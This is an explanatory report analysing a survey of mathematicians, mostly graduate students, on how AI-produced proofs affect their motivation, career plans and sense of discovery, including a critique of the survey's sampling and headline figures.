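| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
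| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Enjoy using AI for research? | 55% no | 31% yes |

About three-quarters of respondents said they would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. Eighty-six chose "very unhappy" and six chose "very happy".

The first row of the table, which has attracted the most attention, shows whether respondents' probability of continuing in academic mathematics had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". Someone whose chance fell from 95% to 90% gave the same answer as someone who had nearly given up. The headline of DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) claims that AI has made 70% of graduate students think of quitting, which goes beyond what that question measured. Another question asked about changing plans "on account of AI". Radar Digital reports that 81% had considered it, but fewer than one in ten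 had decided to.

The sample is a bigger problem. Colleagues passed the form around through mailing lists and group chats, and worried people probably had more reason to fill it in. Suppose people whose chance of staying had fallen were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their true share would then be about 44% instead of 70%. For them to be only as numerous as people whose chance had risen, they would have to have been almost eight times as likely to respond. The survey is therefore fairly reliable about the direction of the result, but not its size. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check.

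Nearly all the answers came in before the October release, and all of them before the Riemann proof.

There are no comparable figures for established mathematicians. In September, more than twenty Fields medallists issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and DeepTech reports that over 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. That shows wide concern, but a petition has no count of those who disagree. At least one survey respondent thought the declaration was "stupid and sad" and wished the medallists had stayed up all night reading the Navier–Stokes proof.

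Two later efforts could reach more senior people. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) invited free-form, public answers and asked about people's place in the profession and the economy, to see how it affects their views. He did not intend the questionnaire to be rigorous. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed to an anonymous exercise in which mathematicians rate statements about AI. Participants need a journal article from the past five years, and theHigherGeometer noted that this excludes new PhDs who have only submitted one.

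### What the differences depend on

Job security clearly affects how mathematicians feel about the change. One young respondent imagined an administrator choosing between paying a postdoc $40,000 a year and buying a professor $2,000 of AI use. Another pointed out that senior researchers proved their expertise before AI could do the same work, and asked how a committee would recognise ability in someone whose papers AI can replicate. Reingold would enjoy seeing a machine prove a favourite conjecture, but a postdoc who had spent a year on it could be left with nothing to show an employer.

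But job security does not fully explain how mathematicians feel. The anonymous student said jobs were not the reason for leaving, and Boggan had no academic post to lose. A permanent job can remove the fear of unemployment without easing the sadness about discovery.

How the change feels also depends on a person's field, since AI has produced more results in some fields than in others. One respondent had seen collaborators' papers lose their value when OpenAI announced a non-sofic group. Another was not yet very discouraged, and credited this partly to working in a low-profile field where few people were using AI to churn out papers.

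It is harder to tell how much the differences come from what people value. The survey asked respondents to choose up to five favourite aspects of mathematics. According to DeepTech, understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty ranked highest, followed by solving problems. More than half said they would not want a career in which the main creative task was "proof digestion", although people with those preferences might be expected to welcome a machine that supplies proofs for them to understand. The survey defined proof digestion as everything between checking a proof and the community deeply understanding it, such as giving talks and writing survey articles.

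The wording may have put some people off. One respondent complained that "digestion" was a word from AI companies' accounts on X. Others doubted that anybody would pay for such work at scale. But people who say they value understanding are also divided. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two peaks. You can walk across and trust every plank, but you don't know why the bridge had to be there because you have never touched the rock in the valley. Another was relaxed about AI: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." The same proof could delight this second person, who wants to have the answer, but disappoint the first, who wants to work it out.

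People who use AI for research say they feel divided in the same way. One had used it to settle a few questions and was excited to see the answers, but missed the struggle. Another sometimes couldn't tell whether an idea came from the AI or from discussing the problem with it. A third could follow every detail of an AI proof and still not feel that the insight was theirs.

Whatever they value about math, people can lose the freedom to talk about unfinished work. Some respondents had become afraid to do so, and one said that you could no longer list open problems at the end of a paper. Members of one laboratory had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. They described it to a visiting student, who then sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. In September, Tao warned in remarks that Willison reposted that even a rumour of someone's work could now trigger a massive AI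 effort to solve the problem. Baez works contentedly and explains whatever he learns, which is easier for someone who doesn't need to be first.

Some respondents thought the discussion was too narrow. One felt like a dinosaur worrying that the shadow of an incoming meteor would spoil a trip to the beach. Another believed that many mathematicians were grieving and would feel better with time, though it is too early to tell. DeepTech reports that the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau welcomed the Riemann proof as a good omen, but Braverman still found his colleagues uneasy two weeks after the proof.
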